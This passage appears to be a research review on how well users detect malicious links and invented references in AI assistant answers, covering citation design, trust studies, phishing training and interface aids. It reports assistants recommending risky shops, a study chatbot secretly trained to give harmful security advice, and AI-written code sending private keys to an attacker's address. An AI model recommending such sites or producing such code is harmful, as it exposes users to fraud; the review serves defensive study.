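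That list may be getting harder to find. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reports that in August the button sometimes moved into a three-dot menu, which adds a click. Search Engine Roundtable didn't know whether this was a test or a permanent change.

Google has made the links in its AI search results more prominent. In February 2026 it began showing groups of links in a pop-up when desktop users hover over them, and it introduced more descriptive link icons on desktop and phones, according to Search Engine Roundtable. In May it announced previews for links within the text. These show details such as the site's name or the page's title, according to *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026), an announcement by a Google vice president. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the previews are only for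 desktop.

Google offers the preview because people may hesitate to click if they aren't sure where a link leads, and it expects the preview to make them more confident. Whether that makes them safer depends on what the preview shows. In Google's example, someone asks where to renew a passport and sees that the link leads to a US State Department page on a "gov" site. Seeing the domain is useful because only government bodies can register one like it. But whoever makes a page chooses its title, so a fake shop can put "official store" in it.

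In Google's Gemini app, a Sources button below or within the answer opens a side panel of links, according to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*. Android Authority's *Gemini could clean up how it shares sources, similar to ChatGPT* (2025) describes a change on Android phones, where a button leading to a separate page replaced a scrollable row of sources under the answer. Anthropic tells Claude users that every answer from a web search includes citations so that they can check the sources themselves.

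All nine assistants that Ouyang and Narechania examined put links in the text of their answers. Seven used icons, five used numbers, and seven showed more detail when the user hovered over a link. Eight offered clickable URLs, but a clickable link may not show its address.

Links are harder to check on a phone because there is no mouse pointer to hover over them. The user usually has to press and hold a link to see its address, or simply open it. People in Reynolds and colleagues' study were less sure how to check a link on a phone than on a computer. If an assistant writes out the address in full, as it may when someone asks for a login page, the user can see it as easily as in an email but still has to read it correctly.

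### Whether citations raise trust

Citations are meant to let people check an answer, but they may also make people trust it without checking. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* with 303 people recruited on Prolific in March 2024. Each person typed ten of their own questions into a website, read short answers from ChatGPT and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10.

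About a third of the participants saw no citations. The others saw either one or five, shown as numbers in square brackets, and could hover over a number to see its web address. The system found these sources by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer, so ChatGPT hadn't used them to write it. For 87 people, the system replaced these sources with random links from other participants' questions.

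Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to be reliable. The gain from none to five, 0.44 points, was less than a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings varied. Participants already trusted answers without citations, so there wasn't much room for trust to rise.

There is only weak evidence that random citations raise trust, although Ding and colleagues report this effect in their abstract. In their statistical model, a relevant citation added 0.39 points to trust and a random one added 0.13. Given how much the ratings varied, the 0.13 increase could easily be due to chance. When they looked only at random citations that people had checked, average trust was 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable either.

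The design of the experiment gives a better reason to think a useless citation can add trust. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. In the rest, they saw only a number in brackets, which looked the same whether the citation was random or relevant. If the numbers added trust in those answers, they did so regardless of where the links led.

But this also casts doubt on the size of the effect. People usually couldn't tell the two kinds of citation apart, so most of the 0.27-point gap between them probably came from chance differences between the participants or their questions. The same kind of chance difference may account for part of the 0.4-point gain from having citations. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

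Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this as sceptical people looking more closely, though looking could also have made people more sceptical. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. This included 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations and 24 of the 96 who saw one. Those who saw five had more links to hover over, and perhaps more reason to be curious.

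Checking a random citation didn't noticeably lower people's trust in later answers, though there were few such cases. Some people may not have realised from the address that the source was irrelevant, and others may have dismissed it as a single mistake. People who come across one bad link may therefore not be careful with the next.

All these ratings were about answers, not links. A person can believe an answer about the Moon but not be willing to type a password into a page it cites. When the link is the answer, as with a login page, trust in the answer is much harder to separate from trust in the link.

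### Trust in well-known names

Some people check only which organisations an answer cites. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center, describes interviews that Nick Hagar and colleagues at Northwestern University held with 20 people who use AI to find news. The interviewees scanned citations for outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, often without clicking. Some described trust as "a transitive property", meaning that if they could trust CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it.

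A citation to CNN doesn't show that CNN published the claim. CJR reports that in a Tow Center experiment, chatbots attributed quotes to the wrong sources, invented links, and sometimes linked to copies of articles instead of the originals.

Twenty interviews are too few to show how common the habit is. The interviewees also knew that AI answers were imperfect and said they still went to authoritative outlets for deeper research or important stories. People may be similarly careful about banking, though the interviews were about news.

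A well-known name could also lead users to trust other links in the same answer. Suppose an answer about a bank cites two newspapers and a regulator, then links to a fake login page. The three genuine sources may make the whole answer look well researched, even though they don't show that the login page is genuine. In Netcraft's 2026 test, an answer with a malicious link usually contained several other links.

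There is some evidence that trust spreads between facts in this way. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025) describes a small earlier study by Capra and Jaime Arguello, in which students used a search engine and an AI chat side by side. The students sometimes trusted unfamiliar information from the chat because it appeared next to facts they knew, which Capra and Arguello called "trust transference". The study didn't test links, so applying the finding to a fake login page is an inference.

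### When the assistant recommends the site

An assistant may also recommend a bad link. In Podqi's test of shopping questions, assistants recommended the risky site as a place to shop in 57% of the answers that contained one, gave it without comment in 34%, and advised the shopper to avoid it in only 9%. Antipov reports that ChatGPT was the most cautious, warning users in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site.

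Gemini and Perplexity must then have given hardly any warnings. If each of the three assistants gave a third of the 6,795 answers, ChatGPT produced about 180 answers with a risky site and warned in about 43 of them. The whole test had only about 55 warnings, so the other two gave about 12 in roughly 430 answers with a risky site, or about 3%. These are estimates from rounded percentages, but the difference between the products is large.

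A recommendation from an assistant may carry more weight than a scammer's own claim. A fake shop has an obvious motive to call itself genuine, whereas an assistant seems to have compared the options, and the user has probably had good answers from it before. The test measured what assistants wrote, and Antipov points out that it doesn't show how many people followed such links or lost money. Nobody has measured how shoppers respond to those answers.

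Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, watched how people acted on bad advice from a chatbot. They told 15 people, none of them security professionals, that they were testing a new chatbot for setting up a work laptop. Each participant had five tasks, in varying order: choosing a password, configuring a firewall, setting up antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the disk and setting the screen lock.

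For the first three tasks, the chatbot was tuned to give sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give harmful advice, such as using a password of three or four characters. Eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some.

The researchers classified participants as distrusting the harmful chatbot in 17 of 28 tasks and the sound one in 8 of 42. But some participants acted on advice they distrusted. One had no experience with firewalls and so followed the harmful firewall instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness".

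People resisted advice that clashed with what they already knew. The harmful chatbot told six people to leave a work computer unlocked, and only one trusted it, since most could see that this was a bad idea. It told six people to run several antivirus programs at once, which is bad practice but sounds like extra protection, and four trusted it.

For a link, the equivalent knowledge is the correct address. A bank's customer often knows it, but a first-time shopper doesn't. The shopper is more like the person with no firewall experience, who may feel uneasy but doesn't know of a better option.

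The experiment probably made people more compliant than they would be at home. They couldn't search the web, had instructions to act on the chatbot's advice, and were using a laptop that wasn't theirs. The experiment also didn't compare the chatbot with a web page or a person giving the same advice, so it can't show that a chatbot is especially persuasive.

### Signs that an assistant can add

An assistant can also help users in ways a phishing email would not, by warning them about a suspicious site, giving the official domain, or showing several sources that point to the same address. Users can ask follow-up questions, and OpenAI's help page suggests telling ChatGPT to search again with a specific source if a result looks wrong.

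Some models already flag companies they can't verify, a warning that a phishing email won't include about its sender. ConsumerAffairs reports on research from Fractl, a digital PR firm, that placed a made-up company alongside five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended the made-up company in 94% to 100% of runs, and two others did so less often or added caveats. Claude Fable 5, the newest model tested, consistently left it out and explained that it couldn't verify the company.

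Trusting an assistant is also usually the right choice, since few answers in Netcraft's 2026 test contained a malicious link. For someone who doesn't know a bank's address, an assistant's answer is much more reliable than a link in an unexpected email. People who readily accept AI answers may have good reason to, since doing so has mostly worked for them.

Warnings are less helpful if they appear in only a small share of the cases that need them. Suppose, in line with Podqi's figures, that 8% of ChatGPT's shopping answers contain a risky site and that it warns in 24% of those. Suppose also that it never warns about a genuine shop. Then 6.2% of the answers without a warning would still contain a risky site. For the three assistants together, the share with a risky site would fall only from 9% of all answers to 8.3% of those without a warning. Shoppers can therefore infer very little from the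 absence of a warning, but those who have seen an assistant give warnings could easily assume that it approves of any site it doesn't warn about.

Follow-up questions have a similar weakness. If an assistant has mistaken a fake site for the real one, asking whether it's sure may only bring up the same evidence. Luo and colleagues found that pasting in the doubtful address can also backfire, because the assistant may just summarise the scammer's page. Asking for the address of the bank's official site, without mentioning the doubtful link, may get a more independent answer.

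### Comparing AI answers with email and search

A direct test would show people a link to the same fake login page in an AI answer, an email or a search result, mix in genuine links, and record who entered a password. Without such a test, researchers can compare how people treat AI answers and search results in general, but not how often people fall for fake links in each.

The study by Mayerhofer and colleagues comes closest, though it had no malicious links. They gave 22 people a screen with a web search on one side and an AI chat on the other, and asked them to answer four health questions, such as whether traction helps low back pain. Participants could use either or both, and explained their thinking aloud.

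Participants' confidence rose on all four questions, but their accuracy did not always rise with it. After searching or chatting, the share who knew that melatonin helps with jet lag rose from 55% to 95%. On the question about traction, which doesn't help, the share who answered correctly fell from 59% to 14%, while average confidence rose from 2.1 to 5.5 out of 7.

Mayerhofer and colleagues found that participants misplaced their trust in both systems, especially the chat, which attracted them with its convenience and seemingly perfect answers. But participants chose their own tools, so the results can't show that the chat caused the mistakes. Almost three quarters used both systems for the traction question, and only 5% used the chat alone. The chat also ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, and didn't link to sources.

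Studies of email suggest that how a link reaches people can strongly affect whether they fall for it. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, people fell far more often for a message that seemed to come from someone they knew than for one asking for card details. A link the user requested from an assistant is probably more like the message from an acquaintance, because the user expects it and is familiar with the source. People may therefore catch fewer malicious links in AI answers than in typical phishing emails, but this comparison doesn't show how many fewer.

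The comparison with search is less clear. People ask for the links in both cases, so an unexpected arrival can't warn them in either. A search page shows more about each site but leaves the choice to the user, who may pick a fake. An assistant makes much of that choice, which could reduce the number of fakes people meet even if they become worse at spotting them. In a made-up example, suppose 10 out of 1,000 people searching for a bank click on a fake result and half of them notice in time, so five are deceived. If an assistant gives a fake link to only 4 out of 1,000 and nobody notices, four are deceived.

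## Do experts do better than novices?

Security experts probably do better than novices once they examine a link, but something usually has to make them suspicious first, and an AI answer gives them little reason to be. Other kinds of expertise help less clearly. People who use technology all day, know the subject they are asking about, or understand how AI models go wrong still pass on false addresses and references without checking them. Researchers have mostly tested experts on emails, websites and academic references, and seldom on links in AI answers.

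### Heavy users of technology

Using technology a lot seems to help very little. The heaviest users in Albakry and colleagues' survey read addresses only slightly better than other people, and technical proficiency didn't predict who did well in the Ottawa eye-tracking study. Lain and colleagues asked participants how much they used devices at work and at home. Among people who got no help with phishing emails, device use, age and education made no significant difference. Among people who had to pick out or retype the domain, average users handled phishing emails worse than the heaviest users, but the lightest users did not. Lain and colleagues suggest that less confident people may have been more alert.

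*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) tested people on fake pages that attackers alter to get past automatic detectors. It found that people who knew more about phishing did better, but people who often visited a brand's site were worse at spotting fakes of it. Frequent visitors may trust a page because it looks the way it always does, as some participants in Ottawa did with their own bank.

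### How security experts catch phishing

For *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails* (2020), Rick Wash interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had caught in their own inboxes. The experts first read each email as anyone would, trying to understand it and how it related to their lives, rather than inspecting its links. As they read, they noticed small things that seemed off. None of these proved anything, but as they added up, the experts felt they needed another explanation. Then some feature of the email, usually a link to take some action, made them think of phishing.

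The expert becomes suspicious only then, and looks for technical details that can settle the question, such as where the link leads. Once she has an answer, she deletes the email or reports it. Experts therefore use the URL mostly to confirm a suspicion they already have.

Jisc's *How to become an expert phish-spotter* (2020), by an adviser at the British body that provides digital services to universities, gives examples of what might seem off. A colleague who normally uses Slack sends an email, a friend writes oddly formally, or a supplier leaves out the order number. Noticing these things takes familiarity with one's usual email, not technical knowledge, which helps in the investigation that follows.

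Ordinary people notice many of the same things as experts. *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection* (Wash, Nthala and Rader, 2021) surveyed 297 Americans with no technical background about one suspicious email each had received. In 95% of cases the email was unexpected, and 76% of people noticed that it asked them to do something. Most people (73%) investigated in some way, most often by looking more closely at the sender's address (36%), and 18% asked somebody else for an opinion. Only 12% looked more closely at a link, and more than a third of those did so by clicking it.

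These two studies describe how people catch phishing, but they can't show how much of it experts and novices catch. Both covered only emails that people had already found suspicious, which leaves out any that fooled someone completely. The survey also excluded 315 otherwise eligible people, about half of the total, because they couldn't remember a suspicious email. The 95% figure also needs a comparison with legitimate emails, since many of those are unexpected too.

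Experts have more ways to investigate an address. *Hunting Phish* (Althobaiti, 2021) reviews the clues that people and software can use, including the text of the URL, redirections, certificates and search results. Experts use some clues that researchers have rarely tried showing to ordinary users. But Althobaiti writes that organisations expect "even skilled and well-trained users" to make some mistakes.

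### What an AI answer gives an expert to notice

Most of the discrepancies in Jisc's examples involve a sender behaving out of character, and an AI answer has no such sender. Links made Wash's experts suspicious, but a link in an AI answer is unlikely to do the same because the user asked for it.

People who know something about the organisation can still notice some discrepancies. A shopper may remember that Russell & Bromley has closed and wonder why an assistant is recommending its official site. A bank's customer may not recognise the address, or may see a request on the linked page for something the real bank never asks for. A user may also get different domains in two answers to the same question. Noticing these things depends more on knowing the bank or shop than on knowing about security, so a regular customer may do better than a security expert who has never used either.

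Once experts are suspicious, their skills should work as well on a link from an assistant as on one from an email. But if they are seldom suspicious, those skills go mostly unused. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Person and setting | Becomes suspicious of a bad link | Recognises it after investigating | Catches it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, email | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| Novice, email | 60% | 60% | 36% |
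| Expert, AI answer | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Novice, AI answer | 10% | 60% | 6% |

The expert investigates equally well in both settings, but her lead over the novice shrinks from 40 percentage points to 3.5. She could avoid this by examining every link before entering a password, whether or not it seems suspicious, and would then catch 95%, but Wash's experts described a different habit.

### Age

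Older adults are often thought to be easy to deceive online, and one study supports this for email. Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, tested 182 people aged 18 to 90 in two ways. Participants rated how suspicious 40 emails were, half of them phishing. The researchers also sent 60 simulated phishing emails to each person's own inbox over 30 days, without telling them, and recorded whether they opened the emails, clicked the links or entered information.

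Older people did worse on both tests, even after the researchers accounted for education and computer literacy. The problem was worst among older people with both weaker working memory and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

The results for behaviour at home are less alarming than they sound, because the measure counted opening an email as well as clicking and entering information. Scores on the rating test correlated only weakly with the home measure (−0.21), so they are a poor guide to how a person behaves at home.

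Other studies disagree about age. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite one in which older people detected more phishing emails, and another in which young adults were more likely to give sensitive information to fake websites. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* describes similarly conflicting results from workplaces. Older employees were more vulnerable in multinational financial organisations, but not in companies that make privacy technology. In another study, younger people were more likely to open phishing emails, while older people were more likely to visit the fake sites.

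Results for students conflict too. *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities* (2026) cites research in which first-year and international students fell for phishing more often than senior and domestic students. But the review of workplace research includes a study from the Emirates in which senior students did worse than junior ones. None of this research tested links from AI assistants, so it gives little reason to expect young users to catch bad links that older ones miss.

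### Knowing the subject

It is hard to count how often professionals follow bad links from AI assistants, but their mistakes with references leave a public record. An invented reference is much like an invented link, and the person who receives it can look it up.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the best direct count, an audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University. They checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 that were probably fabricated, about one in 24,000, spread across 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

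*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a much larger number, estimating that 146,932 invented references entered four large collections of papers in 2025. Three of the collections consist of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The study measured how far the share of untraceable titles had risen above its level before ChatGPT. For biomedical journals, it estimated that 0.27% of references were invented in August 2025, more than 20 times the rate implied by the *Lancet* audit for late 2025. The audit compared references with the records for the identifiers they listed, such as a PubMed number, so it may have missed many fakes without one.

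Zhao and colleagues also provide some evidence that experience helps. They compared papers likely to contain invented references with similar papers from the same field and time. On the preprint site arXiv, last authors in the first group had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than those in the comparison group. In biomedical journals, they had published 27.4% fewer. People who know a field's literature should find it easier to notice a paper that doesn't exist. But experienced researchers may also use AI less, or have more co-authors who could catch a mistake. Papers by small teams did have more invented references.

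Knowing a field can also make a fake reference more convincing. Real researchers named in invented references had 68.8% more publications than authors in a comparable set of genuine references. A specialist who sees a prominent colleague's name on a plausible title has some reason to believe the reference, much as a customer trusts a web address that contains her bank's name.

Reviewers, who are usually specialists, let most invented references through. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained untraceable references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

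Most of those reviewers probably never looked the references up. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) got usable answers from 94 researchers. Among the reviewers, 76.7% said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted copying reference data into their papers unchecked. The time checking takes helps explain why. Xu and colleagues needed sixteen people and about a month to check 2,530 references that their software had flagged.

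### Knowing how AI fails

AI researchers know better than most people that models invent references, but invented references also appear in papers at their own conferences. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one reference to a work that doesn't exist, from three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.

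Xu and colleagues looked at 56,381 papers from AI and security conferences, whose authors include experts in both relevant fields. They confirmed invalid references in 604 papers, or 1.07%. The share was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. That earlier average includes years before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused all the errors.

These figures don't show that AI researchers are more careless than other people, because they probably use AI more for writing, which gives them more chances to make this mistake. Zhao and colleagues found that fields with more signs of AI writing also had more invented references (correlation 0.44). A fair comparison would give experts and novices the same number of AI-written references. In the chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues, everyone got the same number of wrong answers. Knowing AI terms didn't predict whether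 people checked the answers, but people who knew more of the terms did better when the chatbot was wrong.

### When professionals skip the check

李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the journal PNAS retracted a commentary about the ageing brain in July 2026. The commentary's authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers, each of which identifies one real paper, into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references in the published commentary couldn't be found in public databases. Looking up the original numbers would have revealed the problem, but the authors admitted that they hadn't done this before submitting.

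Editors have published faulty references too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* includes an item about an editorial co-written by editors of a higher education journal. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references cited papers that don't exist or gave the wrong journal or authors.

Topaz, who studies AI, told 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary. He knew that chatbots invent references, so he checked them all, but he missed a false one that the chatbot had added. The journal's editor questioned it, and the experience led to the *Lancet* audit. This is only one case, but it shows that an expert can check and still miss a fake, and that a second expert can catch it.

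Some fabricated references are deliberate, so they don't show that an author failed to spot an error. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) points out that the *Lancet* audit offers no way to separate AI errors from fraud, including fraud by businesses that sell fake papers.

Courts have seen similar mistakes. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, usually false citations. In some of the cases, AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company blog about legal AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025.

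The number of cases has tripled in under ten months, though people may also have become better at reporting them. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) notes that the database relies on contributions from the public. The database also includes people who represented themselves in court, so it doesn't count only lawyers' mistakes. It covers only false material that led to a court decision, so it can't show how much went unnoticed.

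Lawyers can't avoid the problem just by using specialised software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which legal tools that search for real cases still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Lawyers have better reason to trust a tool built for legal work than a general chatbot, but they still have to look up the cases.

The court cases are also evidence that checking works. Somebody noticed each invented case in the database, often by trying to look it up. Legal and academic references suit this check because good databases exist and a failed search is a strong warning. The check is becoming a little less reliable for academic work. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of invented papers because other papers have cited them.

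Bad addresses in code are harder to check. The ChatGPT trading script that lost a man his cryptocurrency used solanaapis[.]com, as did the code that others copied from the same campaign. The address had no misspelling and looked like a plausible service for Solana, a cryptocurrency network. Being able to read code would have helped these users only if they had noticed that it sent a private key to an outside address, or had compared that address with Solana's own documentation. Programmers often test unfamiliar code by running it, but running this code with a real key gave the key away.

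## Can training or better interfaces make users reliable?

Training people to spot phishing makes little difference once they are back at work. In one large trial, trained employees clicked slightly fewer fake links than untrained ones, and in another they clicked more. Interface changes can help more, especially if they make people stop and name the site they want to visit. In the most complete test, this halved the share of fake links that people followed, to about a third. All of this evidence comes from emails and web pages. Researchers have tested similar aids in chatbots, but for checking facts rather than links.

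### Training at work

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show anyone who clicks a page explaining the trick, on the theory that people learn best right after a mistake. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested this at a company working in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. The page pointed out the signs they had missed and offered tips, a video and quizzes, but nobody had to read it.

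The half who could get training clicked 3,593 times, and the other half clicked 3,087 times. The gap was wider for dangerous actions such as entering a password. The half who could get training took 2,730 of these actions, and the other half took 2,155. Each half received about 59,000 emails, so the rates for dangerous actions were roughly 4.6% and 3.7%.

Lain and colleagues suspect that the training page gave people a false sense of security. Among those who remembered seeing it, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought it meant the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

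Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, found a small benefit from training at UC San Diego Health. In 2023, they sent 19,789 employees fake phishing emails in eight monthly rounds. After clicking, a control group saw only an error page, while four other groups saw training. The training was either general or about the email they had just fallen for, and either a page to read or a set of questions to answer. Averaged over the ten emails used, about 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points.

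The choice of email mattered much more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

The hospital's staff also had to take an online security course every year. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before. This comparison could miss a benefit that lasts all year, since most employees had taken the course within the past 12 months. But Ho and colleagues expected any benefit to fade, as it had in earlier studies, and they saw no sign of fading.

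Most people barely looked at the training pages shown after they clicked a simulated phishing message. Depending on the type of training, 37% to 51% of visits ended immediately, and people completed only 24% of sessions. Those who finished a question-and-answer lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking a later simulated phishing message. They may have been more careful people to begin with, but those who finished a plain-text page showed no such reduction.

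These lessons taught people to notice warning signs in emails, so they would carry over poorly to AI answers, which lack many of those signs. An AI company would also have trouble copying the method, because it would have to give its users fake links on purpose.

### Why laboratory courses look better

Short courses teach people something. Ho and colleagues review experiments, mostly with university students, in which people scored higher on security quizzes or sorted emails more accurately after a class or a video. In role-play experiments, people made similar gains when they were trained after making a mistake.

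The participants in these experiments volunteered and gave the lesson their attention. In one study they spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas three quarters of the training visits at the hospital lasted less than a minute. Many of the tests also came soon after the lesson. When researchers tested people four or five months later, scores had fallen back to their starting level, and in one study the gain disappeared within a month. Someone sorting emails for an experiment also has no other work to do at the time, unlike a nurse reading messages between patients.

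Games that teach people to break URLs into their parts have a similar weakness. Lain and colleagues, who review these games in their study of inspection tasks, report that players struggle to use this skill outside the games.

Some workplace studies reported that staff clicked less as training went on, but they had no untrained group for comparison, so the later emails may just have been easier to spot. At the hospital, switching from the vacation email to the Outlook one would have cut the click rate from 31% to 2% without any training.

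Ho and colleagues describe a smaller, later trial in which employees who received training did no better than employees who only got an email warning them of consequences if they failed again. This suggests that the benefit of training comes from the reminder it provides. If so, the best time for a reminder is probably when someone is about to click.

### Making the domain easier to see

The least demanding aid makes the registered domain stand out. Internet Explorer 8 did this by showing the domain in black and the rest of the address in grey. In the 2011 paper *Does Domain Highlighting Help People Identify Phishing Sites?*, Lin, Greenberg and colleagues showed 22 people 16 web pages in this browser, half of them fake. The participants recognised 25% of the fakes and rated 57% as safe. When told to look at the address bar, they recognised 34% and still rated 44% as safe.

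Everyone in the study saw the highlighting, so the study shows how badly people did with it but not how much it helped. Nine of the 22 participants judged pages only by their content and brand. One participant noticed that the highlighted part of a fake bank site's address was strange, but trusted the page anyway because "banks are secure".

A browser can also hide all of a URL except the domain, so that amazon[.]com[.]books-online[.]de becomes books-online[.]de. In *Spot the phish by checking the pruned URL*, Volkamer, Renaud and Gerber compared this with highlighting. They showed 411 people in Germany screenshots of eight genuine and eight fake login pages and asked whether they would enter their password. Then they told everyone to concentrate on the address bar and showed the same pages again.

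In the first round, 46% of participants didn't look at the address. Detection in this group rose from 36% to 60% with the shortened address and the instruction to look, but reached only about 50% with the full address and a highlighted domain. Neither format made people better or worse at recognising genuine pages. Seeing every page twice may explain some of the improvement, but not the difference between the formats. Volkamer and colleagues call their results a best case because judging the pages was the participants' only task.

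In August 2020, Google began a trial that showed some Chrome users only the domain of a URL during their everyday browsing, according to The Daily Swig's *Grand omnibox experiment failed to hit the mark*. A developer removed the feature the following June because it "didn't move relevant security metrics", according to Chromium's *Delete simplified domain experiment*, a note attached to the browser's public code. The note doesn't name the metrics. Some users had disliked the change, and The Record's *Google abandons experiment to show simplified domain URLs in Chrome* quotes one who felt as if they were always on a site's home page.

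Nobody had told Chrome's users to look at the address bar, which probably explains much of the difference from the German experiment.

### Explaining the link

A tooltip, the small box that appears when someone points at a link, shows the address where the person is already looking. The format of the address hardly matters there: in the experiment by Mossano and colleagues, detection ranged from 71% with the plain address to 76% with the domain alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who pointed at the links for longer did better, up to about four to six seconds, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

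Mossano and colleagues also describe two tooltips that force people to slow down. In an experiment by Petelka and others, some participants could open a link only from inside a warning tooltip, and this group clicked on phishing links less than any other. The TORPEDO add-on puts the domain in bold and blocks the link for three seconds. People who used it did better than people who saw the address at the bottom of the window.

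A longer explanation can include facts that the address doesn't show. Althobaiti worked with experts and ordinary users to design a report that lists facts about a URL, points out possible tricks and uses colours to show how serious they are. In an online test, the report helped people judge accurately whether URLs were safe. Other designs show how old or popular a site is. This could help with phantom domains, because a bank's login page on a three-week-old domain looks suspicious even to someone who doesn't know the bank's address.

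But people have to read the explanation, and more detail doesn't always help. In the company trial, Lain and colleagues also tested warnings above the fake emails. Employees who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times. A short warning that the email looked suspicious cut this to 1,427 clicks. A longer one that gave reasons cut it to 1,289, but that was not a reliable improvement on the short one.

Warnings prevented about two thirds of clicks, far more than training did in either trial. But the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, which gave them an unrealistic advantage. Real software would also flag some genuine messages, and people would learn that a warning can be wrong.

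### Asking people where they want to go

Inspection tasks, in which people must pick out the domain after they click, require the most from users. Lain and colleagues tested these tasks on 2,673 people: 1,573 in the main American experiment, 500 in a longer follow-up, and 300 each in Germany and Japan. Participants believed they were trying out a new email program. In the main experiment, each played an employee with 15 minutes to deal with 14 emails, three of which were phishing.

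A control group got no help. A second group saw the address again after clicking and had to confirm that they wanted to go there. A third had to drag the pieces of the address into place, a task that took effort but that they couldn't get wrong. The largest group had to inspect the address by selecting, highlighting or retyping the domain.

| Help after clicking | Phishing links followed | Genuine links followed |
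|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 90.6% |
| Seeing the address again and confirming | 57.2% | 87.9% |
| Dragging the pieces into place | 61.0% | 89.4% |
| Inspection tasks | 35.0% | 82.1% |

The paper's conclusion gives 25% for the inspection tasks, which doesn't match its results. Dragging the pieces worked no better than looking at the address again, so the benefit probably comes from discovering a misreading rather than from effort alone.

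The most effective task depended on how the URL was disguised. When a familiar name was in the subdomain, people followed 28% of the links after retyping, 31% after selecting and 35% after highlighting, compared with 76% in the control group. When the name was misspelled, people still followed 47% of the links after highlighting, far more than after retyping, because a person can highlight "googie" without noticing the misspelling.

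Retyping was the slowest task, at about ten seconds. The whole session took the task group 14 minutes and the control group less than ten, though the task group probably spent some of that time on instructions and extra questions.

The tasks probably also made people more suspicious of genuine links. They reported 16.9% of these links as phishing, compared with 8.6% in the control group. Lain and colleagues write that the difference wasn't statistically significant, but the follow-up produced a similar gap in the share of genuine links that people opened.

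Users' mistakes were a poor sign of a phishing link. In the highlighting task, people made mistakes on 30% of genuine links and 31% of phishing links. The difference was larger in the retyping task, at 19% of genuine links and 31% of phishing links. Depending on the task, 36% to 57% of those who made a mistake on a phishing link continued even after the program pointed out the mismatch. A better program could ignore harmless slips, such as highlighting the whole address, which would make its warnings more believable.

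In the follow-up, the researchers put an unfamiliar, suspicious-looking address into both a phishing email and a genuine one. The tasks raised the share of people who reported it from 60% to 82% in the phishing email but made no difference in the genuine one, probably because people trusted that message and judged the link by it. A wrong link in an AI answer is more like the second case, since it comes from a source the user trusts.

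### Aids in chatbots

Chatbot designers have mostly tried to show how reliable an answer is. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 American users and ran an experiment with 5,151 participants. The participants saw a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or a note about sources, and others had nothing added. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes its own chatbot.

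The indicators slightly changed people's first impressions, such as how accurate they thought the answer was, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical about medical answers regardless of the indicator. The experiment measured impressions and didn't test whether anyone avoided a harmful mistake.

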